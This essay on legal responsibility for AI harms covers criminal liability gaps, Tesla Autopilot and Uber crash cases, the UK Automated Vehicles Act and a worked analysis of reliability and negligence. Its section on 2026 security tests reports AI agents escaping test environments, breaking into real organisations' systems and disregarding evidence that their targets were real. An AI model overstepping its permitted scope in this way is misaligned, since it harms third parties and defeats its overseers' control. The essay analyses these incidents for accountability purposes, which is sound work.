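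He works through five scenarios, including an anonymous user, a group of users and a network of many agents, and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired humans would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for the user who deliberately orders a crime. Ten depend on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no.

These numbers make the problem look larger than it is. Five of the nine negative answers concern the AI agent, which current law can never convict, and it does not matter if one party escapes conviction when another is guilty. The real gap is in cases like the pyramid scheme, where the answer can be no for every party. Even there, Krook assumes that the developer could not foresee the crime, and that assumption becomes less plausible each time an agent does something similar.

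The legal scholars Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024) use the term "hard AI crime" for cases in which an AI agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no human has the necessary guilt and the software cannot deserve punishment. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it.

The two works propose very different remedies. Krook would mostly change what prosecutors have to prove about people:

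- Users and the humans whom agents hire would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge.
- Anyone who knowingly bypassed a model's safeguards to cause harm could face a new offence.
- Developers would be strictly liable for harm to whole societies or their infrastructure, much as chemical manufacturers can be for pollution.
- Courts could infer a company's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian law allows. A company that barely tested its agents could then be reckless even if no single manager was.

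Strict liability would close the gap by convicting people who had done nothing wrong. If everyone knew that agents occasionally make threats, the careful builder in the table's last row would be guilty despite her precautions. A criminal conviction normally expresses blame, so convicting her would be hard to reconcile with the Declaration's fifth clause, which bars blame when a reliable system causes harm in its intended use. Holding people liable only for well-known risks they failed to guard against would be fairer, but that is close to ordinary negligence.

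Krook also doubts that human approval can solve the problem, since an agent may take hundreds of steps and approving each would slow it greatly. A person could approve only the critical steps, but these are not always obvious. For example, sending an email is trivial unless the email contains a company's secrets.

Nerantzi and Sartor would give up looking for someone to blame and try to deter the software instead, under a system of sanctions separate from criminal law. They draw on the economic theory of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain g against the probability p of detection and the size S of the sanction. Crime does not pay if

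pS > g

If market manipulation would earn a trading agent £10,000 and the chance of detection is 5 per cent, the sanction has to exceed £200,000 to make manipulation unprofitable on average. An agent built to maximise its returns would then avoid manipulation even if it felt no guilt or fear, as long as it counted the sanction as a cost.

Krook objects that punishing software is impractical. A user can avoid a penalty on one copy of a model by opening a new chat, while a penalty on the whole model also affects copies that did nothing wrong. He adds that software feels no guilt, but a scheme that relies only on disincentives doesn't require guilt. The objection about copies is stronger, because a sanction deters only if it changes how later copies behave. Someone has to build that sanction into the system, and developers will do so reliably only if the law gives them a reason to.

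Other scholars would adapt the law on animals. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal from Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard to classify AI systems by risk and by whether anyone can answer for them. Owners would be responsible for their systems as they are for their dogs, and riskier systems would be regulated more closely, as dangerous breeds are. The hardest cases are dangerous systems without an owner, which the proposal compares to wolves. The article gives the 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face as a real example, but it fits poorly because the agents belonged to OpenAI.

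### The security tests of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during security tests. According to *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026), Meta and Google later reported similar incidents.

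None of the companies' accounts suggests that anyone ordered a break-in at a real organisation, but Anthropic had asked for a simulated one. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, covers four incidents in which the company had told the models to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional target's computer. Anthropic also told them that there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack. OpenAI said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during its test (Tech Policy Press, 2026).

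Breaking into a computer that was set up to be broken into is not a crime, so authorising such an exercise is different from authorising an offence. The Montreal clause applies to the companies only if they were negligent.

There is a fair case that Anthropic was careless. In its first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with the outside firm that built the tests and said neither side had known about the open connection. It conceded that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. These are ordinary precautions, so it is easier to call Anthropic careless for omitting them. One incident dated from January, and the company did not find it until August. In its favour, Anthropic looked for the incidents itself and notified the organisations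 affected.

Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It accepted the job of preventing another incident, but did not admit blame or liability. It presented the statement as part of a "blameless" review, in which engineers study a failure without looking for a culprit.

In July Anthropic thought that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September, after finding that the models had tended to disregard evidence that the targets were real. It called some of their behaviour reckless, meaning that they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. In criminal law, however, a person or company must have been reckless. A model's recklessness could help the company's defence if nobody could have expected it, but Anthropic had described milder forms of this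 behaviour in earlier reports.

The allegations against OpenAI are more serious. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises the state's complaint, which describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI learned of it days later, from Hugging Face. The company also told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed earlier signs that its agents were escaping. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends partly on how many of the testing incidents it knew about before July, because those it discovered later could not have warned it.

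### Prosecutions and lawsuits

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, punishes people who knowingly enter a computer without authorisation. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that even if an agent acts intentionally, this would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". But Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, thought the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly.

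The FBI had announced no investigation by late September. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested that it would focus on people who build models in order to commit crimes. That focus would cover the first branch of the Montreal clause but not the second. According to an Auton AI News article, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026), prosecutors had filed no criminal charges over OpenAI's incidents by mid-October. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed extending the hacking law to "AI agent operators". Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI, but it began before the Hugging Face attack, and Rinkerman (2026) discusses it in connection with harm from chatbots.

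Civil cases have moved faster. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. It claims that OpenAI's staff caused the Hugging Face break-in "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit relies partly on California's computer crime law and seeks a court order against further intrusions. LASST was not a victim of the attack, so it argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

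California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. It wants a court order, fines of $2,500 per violation and the surrender of any profits from the misconduct. OpenAI replied that the state is singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory faces. Following common practice can help a defendant show that it took reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless.

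No court has yet tested the allegations in either suit. California is suing OpenAI for endangering and misleading the public, whereas the Montreal clause would make a negligent company responsible for the hacking itself.

The organisations the agents entered have been less eager to sue. *OpenAI та Anthropic можуть опинитися під судом через атаки ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he did not intend to sue, although he thought companies should be held accountable for such incidents. If neither a victim nor a public authority brings a claim, even clear negligence may have no legal consequences.

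### Blaming the machine or its reader

In civil cases, companies have tried to avoid liability by blaming the software or the person who trusted it. Courts and legislators have begun to reject both arguments.

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares. The chatbot wrongly said that passengers could claim the discount after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked the chatbot's answer against another page of the same website. The same reasoning would apply if a human employee had given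 the wrong information. The award was only about 650 Canadian dollars, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries that appear above its search results, ruling that they were Google's own statements. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that Google had said users could check the summaries for themselves and generally knew not to trust AI blindly.

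Google's defence, like the argument for a human final decision-maker, relies on a person to catch the mistakes, in this case the reader. But someone searching the web has no duty to check the results and often lacks the knowledge to do it. A radiologist has both the duty and the training, so the ruling would not excuse her for following an AI system carelessly. Relying on readers also fails to protect the people a summary describes. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario because a summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

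Schneier, a security researcher, argues that companies should answer for AI as they do for employees, because otherwise they could escape liability for mistakes by replacing staff with software.

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, writes part of this idea into law. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). If the customer sued the builder in California, the builder could not defend herself by saying that the agent came up with the threat on its own.

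AB 316 does not affect her other defences. She could still argue that something else caused the harm, that she could not have foreseen it, or that another party, such as the agent's developer, was more at fault. If the customer had to prove negligence, the careful builder would probably win and the careless one lose, as before AB 316. A strict product liability claim would depend less on what anyone could foresee.

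LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming its agents for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agents did, and it has already called their behaviour "unexpected" and "unprecedented". The 80 other incidents will make that harder to argue, at least if OpenAI knew about any of them before July.

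## Driver assistance crashes: splitting fault between driver and manufacturer

After a crash involving driver assistance, the manufacturer usually argues that the driver should have been watching, whereas OpenAI can argue that nobody could have predicted what its agents would do. Driver assistance systems, which engineers call Level 2 automation, steer the car and control its speed, but the driver must monitor the road and take over when necessary. Unlike the loan officer, who has a recommendation to approve, the driver has to notice the car's mistakes and correct them himself, often within seconds.

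In the leading American case, *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury put 67 per cent of the fault for a fatal crash on the driver and 33 per cent on the manufacturer.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot combined Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, with a cruise control that adjusted the car's speed to the traffic. The cruise control was limited to 45 miles per hour on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

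The car had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the case to trial. The car neither sounded an alarm nor braked. About a minute earlier, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while McGee was overriding it. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before the impact.

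McGee told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and wasn't looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, a distance he would cover in about 11 seconds at his speed. He knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. But he testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and expected it to stop for a parked car.

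### Warnings, design and marketing

Angulo and the Benavides family accepted that McGee had been careless, but argued that Tesla had sold a system that encouraged this kind of carelessness and did too little to guard against it.

The owner's manual restricted Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads "with a fully attentive driver". It also warned that the cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle when the car was traveling faster than 50 miles per hour. McGee had not read the manual. In Florida, failing to read a warning normally defeats a claim that it was inadequate, but the plaintiffs argued that the manual, available on the car's touchscreen, was too hard to find and use. Judge Beth Bloom left this question to the jury. She also held that the messages on the car's display were closer to instructions than warnings, because they told drivers to pay attention without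 mentioning the risk of injury or death.

The plaintiffs also identified three faults in the design. Tesla (2025) answered each of them in its motion to overturn the verdict.

| Alleged fault | Plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on where Autopilot worked | The car let McGee use it on a rural road, although Cadillac already blocked its own system outside suitable roads | Over 70 models offered driver assistance in 2019, and only one Cadillac had this limit, because its drivers could take their hands off the wheel |
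| Weak monitoring of the driver | Autopilot did not make sure that McGee was paying attention | Only four cars used cameras to watch the driver, and McGee's hands were on the wheel for the last 20 seconds |
| No braking for the Tahoe | The car detected it and did nothing | No car sold in 2019 could have stopped, and braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms |

The argument about braking is the weakest of the three. Mary Cummings, one of the plaintiffs' own experts, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency brake or the brake had failed on its own. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, and few drivers would want a car that overrode the accelerator.

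The argument about monitoring is much stronger. Tesla cites McGee's hands on the wheel as proof that he was in control, but he was looking for his phone at the time, which suggests that the sensor was a poor measure of attention. Tesla's records showed that Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched it on again. On his last trip, he had already had one lockout and five audible warnings. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' other expert on the system, suggested that Tesla could have disabled Autosteer for a week after three lockouts.

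The evidence on marketing was only loosely connected to McGee. A Tesla video had described the person in the driver's seat as being there only "for legal reasons". Two days before the crash, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that, probably by the following year, human intervention would make driving less safe. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, thought the car could drive itself. But nobody showed that McGee had seen the video or heard Musk's claims, and he did not think Musk had influenced his purchase. Bloom rejected a separate claim for negligent misrepresentation. The marketing still mattered at trial because, under Florida law, whether a design is defective can depend on what an ordinary consumer would expect of it.

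Tesla also denied that any fault in the car had caused the crash, which it said before the trial "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" (Fortune, 2025). This claim is hard to accept because both sides agreed in court that Autopilot was still at least partly engaged as the car approached the junction. Tesla's better argument was that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. The plaintiffs' experts conceded this and acknowledged that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. But under Florida law, the plaintiffs only had to prove that a defect was more likely than not a substantial factor in the injuries, not that Autopilot was the only or main cause.

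### The verdict and the damages

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* interprets the August 2025 verdict as support for the plaintiffs' theories about where drivers could use Autopilot and how well it monitored them. The fault percentages alone cannot confirm that interpretation. They are also less exact than they look, because mock jurors differ widely when they divide fault between similar parties.

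News reports gave the award as either $243 million or $329 million. The higher figure, which Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* uses, consists of $200 million in punitive damages and $129 million for the whole of the harm. Tesla owes only its own share of the second sum:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

Of this, $19.5 million is for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million is for Angulo. The remaining $86.4 million is McGee's 67 per cent share, but he was not a defendant because he had already settled with the plaintiffs. Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so if McGee settled for less than $86.4 million, the plaintiffs bear the shortfall. Under joint and several liability, which some scholars propose for careless AI companies, the plaintiffs could have tried to collect McGee's share from Tesla too.

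Marquette's article points out that a driver in McGee's position who sued Tesla over his own injuries would usually receive nothing, because most states bar claims by people who are mainly at fault. A manufacturer can therefore owe millions for a defect that kills a bystander but nothing if the same defect kills a driver who was mainly at fault.

The jury did not reduce the punitive damages to reflect McGee's fault, because these damages are meant to punish Tesla for its own conduct. The plaintiffs won compensation under strict liability, without having to show that Tesla was careless, but punitive damages required clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages, partly because the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability.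 The group concedes that Florida courts have sometimes allowed such damages in strict liability cases. Its argument is still a reason not to treat "33 per cent" as a measure of Tesla's moral blame.

Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash*. In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported.

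Tesla has asked the federal court of appeals for the Eleventh Circuit to overturn the finding of liability or, failing that, to reduce the damages. Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court applies this cap to Tesla's share of the compensation, the punitive damages would fall to about $128 million and the total to $170 million. Tesla also argues that under the US Constitution, the punitive damages in this case can't exceed the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

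The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the cap, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). Electrek reported that a bill to limit such liability in Florida died in committee in March 2026 but that its sponsor can file it again. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

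### Foreseeable misuse

The fifth clause of the Montreal Declaration's responsibility principle rules out blame for harm from a reliable system only if people used it as intended. McGee did not meet this condition by the standard of Tesla's manual, because he was on the wrong kind of road and was not paying attention. Tesla concludes that he alone was at fault, but the clause does not determine who is to blame when a system is not used as intended.

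Product liability law deals with this situation through the idea of foreseeable misuse, which is use that goes against the instructions but that the manufacturer should expect. For example, people stand on kitchen chairs to change light bulbs. If a chair collapses under an adult who does this, it may be defective even if a label under the seat forbids standing on it.

Florida has two tests for a defective design, and both account for foreseeable misuse. Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect when used as intended or in another way the manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Under the risk-utility test, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Jurors must apply both tests in light of the technology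 that existed when the manufacturer made the product.

Without this doctrine, a manufacturer could avoid responsibility for the most common dangerous uses by forbidding them in its manual, even if its design allowed them and its advertising encouraged them. Tesla's manual restricted Autosteer to highways, but its software let drivers use it on roads like Card Sound Road. In 2017, the US National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida noted that Tesla did not respond. A manufacturer's design, records and advertising can be better evidence than its manual of how it expects drivers to use a system.

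The evidence that Tesla's advertising was misleading has become stronger since the trial. According to Electrek, a California judge ruled in December 2025 that Tesla's use of the name "Autopilot" was misleading, and in February 2026 Tesla agreed to drop the name to avoid a 30-day suspension of its sales in the state. Neither the ruling nor the agreement proves that the name misled McGee.

Florida law does not make manufacturers pay for every accident they could foresee, since almost any product can injure someone who misuses it. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes how far companies must go to make their products foolproof as an old question. The answer depends largely on the drawbacks of a safer design. Confining Autopilot to highways would also have denied its help to attentive drivers on other roads, while a week's ban after three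 lockouts would mainly have affected people who kept ignoring the warnings.

The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict will discourage innovation, because a company that adds one safety feature may have to pay for leaving out others. This is a serious objection to the claim about emergency braking. A car that brakes in some emergencies is safer than one that never does, and a manufacturer should not be worse off for offering it. The objection is less convincing for driver monitoring and limits on where Autopilot works, because they guard against misuse of Autopilot itself. If the law ignored foreseeable misuse, a company that collected evidence of it, as Tesla did, would have little financial reason to act.

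On a sensible reading of "used as intended", a developer could therefore rely on the limits it sets only if it takes reasonable steps to keep people within them. McGee was still careless even if Tesla should have expected drivers like him, so the jury could find both at fault without contradiction.

### Uber's test car and the moral crumple zone

In Arizona, the law treated Uber and its safety driver very differently after a fatal crash. On 18 March 2018, one of the company's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

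The NTSB found that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software lost track of where she was heading. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking. To avoid false alarms, it had programmed its own system to wait one second before braking hard. Vasquez looked up about a second before the crash.

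The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the Uber test driver's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The phone was streaming a television show, which her lawyers said she was only listening to. The NTSB also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision, and doing too little about the complacency that sets in when people monitor automation. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it rarely checked recordings from the driver-facing camera.

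Uber settled with Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and in 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and received three years' probation.

Critics often describe Vasquez as one of Madeleine Elish's moral crumple zones, blamed for a failure that was largely beyond her control. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can protect the reputation of the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control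 of the plane. They received much of the blame, although years of automated flying had left them with little practice for such an emergency.

One objection is that some operators really are careless. Vasquez's main job was to watch the road, and the NTSB thought an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. McGee fits Elish's term even less well. He was driving his own car, chose to exceed the cruise control's limit and took his eyes off a road he knew well.

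Elish's idea of the crumple zone remains useful if we ask how a reasonable person would have done in the same seat. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, warned that drivers can become complacent when a system seems highly reliable. A safety driver who misses a hazard after hours of uneventful monitoring may be a crumple zone in Elish's sense. One who has a show playing on her phone is at fault, but her employer can also be at fault for leaving her alone and not checking on her. The Arizona outcome looks unfair mainly because Uber's failures had no criminal consequences. The outcome also fits the experimental finding that people can judge a user more harshly when they hear nothing about the developer.

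### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach, at least for self-driving cars. The government may authorise a feature as self-driving only if the car can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). While the feature is engaged, the person in the driver's seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, including the most serious, such as causing death by dangerous driving.

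A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is responsible for the driving instead. If the car breaks traffic rules or the company fails in its other duties, the government can fine the company, order it to fix the problem or compensate people, or suspend the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it withholds or misrepresents information that affects safety. If a car needs no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it.

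The user-in-charge keeps some duties. He must be qualified and fit to drive, stay awake in the driver's seat and keep off his mobile phone. He must also take over when the system issues a "transition demand", and he loses his immunity if he hasn't done so by the end of the warning period. He remains responsible for matters unrelated to how the car drives, such as insurance, roadworthiness, children's seat belts, parking and tolls.

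The moral crumple zone is most likely to return through the transition demand, the car's warning that the driver must take back control. A driver who was allowed to stop watching the road will need time to understand what is happening. If the warning gives too little time, the law could again blame the driver for a crash they had little chance of preventing.

The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's level of safety, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking for their phones. It can be applied to a fleet's overall record or to a single crash, and the results can differ. A fleet might have far fewer crashes than careful humans and still occasionally hit someone whom any careful human would have avoided.

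A separate British law of 2018 governs compensation. When an authorised car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Unlike Angulo and the Benavides family, the victim does not have to prove a defect first.

| | Who monitored the road | Who could prevent the crash | Who was punished | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
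| *Benavides* | McGee was supposed to | McGee, by watching; Tesla, on the jury's view, through better design or warnings | Tesla, through punitive damages now under appeal | Tesla, for its 33 per cent; McGee settled separately |
| Uber in Arizona | Vasquez was supposed to | Vasquez, by watching; Uber, through better software and supervision | Vasquez | Uber, in a settlement |
| UK Act, with self-driving engaged | The car; no human has to | The authorised company; the user only after a transition demand | The company, through regulatory penalties | The insurer first, which may recover the money |

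Most of this scheme was not yet operating in late 2026. The government cannot authorise any car until the safety principles take effect. In June 2025 it said it planned to allow small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, no private motorist can claim the immunity yet.

The Act would not have protected McGee even if it had applied in Florida. Autopilot needed constant supervision, so it would have counted as driver assistance, and he would have remained responsible for the driving. Tesla might have been prosecuted for its advertising, however, because the Act makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could lead drivers to think they need not pay attention. The Act would not have given Vasquez immunity either, since Uber's test car depended on her to watch the road. The immunity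 covers only people whom the technology has relieved of watching the road, so it leaves out the drivers most likely to become moral crumple zones.

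## The argument that nobody is to blame when a reliable system fails

Unlike McGee's crash, some accidents happen even though the system has passed its tests and everyone has used it properly. Under the fifth clause of the Montreal Declaration's responsibility principle, it is unreasonable to blame the people who developed or used the system in such cases.

### The steps of the argument

The Declaration does not defend the clause, but the obvious argument for it is short:

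1. It is reasonable to blame people for a harm only if they were at fault.
2. Developing a system that is proven to be reliable, or using it as intended, is not a fault.
3. So it is not reasonable to blame people who did only this for the harm the system causes.

The first premise is hard to deny, because blaming someone morally means holding them at fault. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on the second premise and on the word "only" in the conclusion, a word the clause itself leaves out. A developer can build a reliable system but hide a flaw that affects a few people, and a hospital can use the system as intended but skip a cheap safety check.

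Unless "reliable" and "as intended" rule out such lapses, the clause excuses people who deserve blame. If they do rule them out, the clause is true but adds little to the claim that careful people are not to blame. Its practical value depends on how much can be inferred from a system's reliability about the care people took.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a hospital group buys software that sets the dose of a blood thinner. Its pharmacists used to work out each dose and got three in every 10,000 wrong, while the software gets one in 10,000 wrong. If every wrong dose seriously injures a patient, the software's errors injure 100 people over a million doses, compared with the 300 that the pharmacists' errors would have injured.

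These are mostly different people. The software might repeat 10 of the pharmacists' mistakes and make 90 of its own.

| | Pharmacists would have been wrong | Pharmacists would have been right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software is wrong | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Software is right | 290 | 999,610 | 999,900 |
| Total | 300 | 999,700 | 1,000,000 |

The software spares 290 people and injures 90 who would otherwise have been safe. A different overlap would change both figures by the same amount, so the number of people injured would still fall by 200.

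One of the 90 might complain that she would be healthy if the hospital had kept its old method. She is right, but this does not show that anybody did wrong. When the hospital bought the software, nobody could have known she would be among the 90. As far as anyone could tell, the change cut her own risk by two thirds.

Her injury also doesn't show that the software is worse than its developer claimed, but a run of mistakes might. A hospital that gives 50,000 doses a month should expect about five wrong ones. Chance alone would produce a month with 12 or more only about once in 15 years, so staff who saw 12 and did nothing could deserve blame.

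The choice to deploy the software is also open to criticism. Suppose 20,000 of the million doses go to patients with kidney disease, who suffer 60 of the 100 mistakes. Their risk is 30 in 10,000 doses. If the pharmacists were equally accurate with all patients, that is ten times the risk these patients faced before, and the hospital can't tell them that the change was in their interest. If it had left them to the pharmacists and used the software for everyone else, there would have been 46 injuries instead of 100, with 6 of them among the kidney patients. A system can be safer than people on average, and using it for everyone can still be a mistake.

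### The cost of a precaution

American judges sometimes test for negligence with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. It is negligent to leave out the precaution if

B < PL

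Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm.

Suppose an average injury costs £30,000, and a pharmacist's check costs £2 per dose and catches half of the wrong doses. Checking all million doses would prevent 50 injuries. Each check would be worth 0.00005 × £30,000 = £1.50, less than its £2 cost, so the hospital isn't negligent if it skips them. Among the kidney patients, however, the checks would prevent 30 injuries in 20,000 doses. Each would be worth 0.0015 × £30,000 = £45, so the hospital would be negligent to skip them, provided it knew or should have known about the higher risk.

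The software's overall error rate is the same in both calculations. Its reliability therefore cannot show by itself that the hospital took reasonable care.

The formula is a rough guide even in law. Its result depends on the price somebody puts on pain and disability, and at £50,000 per injury it would be worth checking every dose. The formula also adds up costs and benefits regardless of who receives them, so it could justify a large risk to a few patients in exchange for small savings for many. And it doesn't cover every moral fault. A hospital that knew about the danger to kidney patients and said nothing would have wronged them even if each check had cost £100.

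### Proof of reliability

If injured patients had to prove that the software was unreliable, a developer that had done no testing would be better protected than one that had tested thoroughly and found errors. It makes more sense to require whoever relies on the clause to prove that the software was reliable.

That proof has to cover the patients at greatest risk. About 10,000 test doses without a mistake would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is no higher than the pharmacists' three in 10,000. In a typical sample, however, only 200 of those doses would go to people with kidney disease, and the software would have a better than even chance of getting all 200 right. The developer could honestly report a perfect result while having learned little about these patients. To show the same error rate for them, it would need 10,000 test doses for people with kidney disease,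 or a typical sample of half a million.

Conditions can also change after the tests. Suppose the hospital's laboratory starts reporting kidney function in different units, and nobody adjusts the software. The code is the same and the nurses use it as before, but the old test results no longer apply. Whoever changed the units without checking the effect may be at fault, and so may a developer that never warned hospitals about the problem. A change of units is not hard to anticipate, and the prudence principle of Montréal Declaration Responsible AI requires everyone involved in developing AI to anticipate harmful consequences as far as possible.

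Finally, a user may have reason to doubt a particular output of a system that is usually right. Suppose half of the software's 100 wrong doses are at least five times the patient's previous dose, and so are 150 of the correct doses. When a nurse sees such a jump, the chance of an error is 50 in 200, or one in four, rather than the usual one in 10,000, and she should call the pharmacist. The loan officer is in a similar position if he sees a score of 560 on a healthy file.

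The clause is therefore easiest to defend as a presumption. If there is good evidence that the software was reliable for patients like this one, in conditions like these, and that people used it properly, it is fair to assume that nobody was careless until someone shows otherwise. The patient could still show that the hospital had skipped an easy check or that the nurse had ignored a warning.

### Doubts about the responsibility gap

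If nobody was careless, the patient's injury looks like one of Matthias's responsibility gaps. In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman divides philosophers into those who doubt that such gaps exist, those who accept that they do but see little reason for concern, and those who are concerned.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cope with new technology. Danaher (2022) summarises his reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If people can trace the harm to a responsible human, there is no responsibility gap. If they can't, and a machine is not a fitting target for blame, then the demand to blame someone was mistaken, so there is still no gap. Tigard also thinks that some kinds of responsibility may apply to some machines, which conflicts with the Declaration's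 opening clause.

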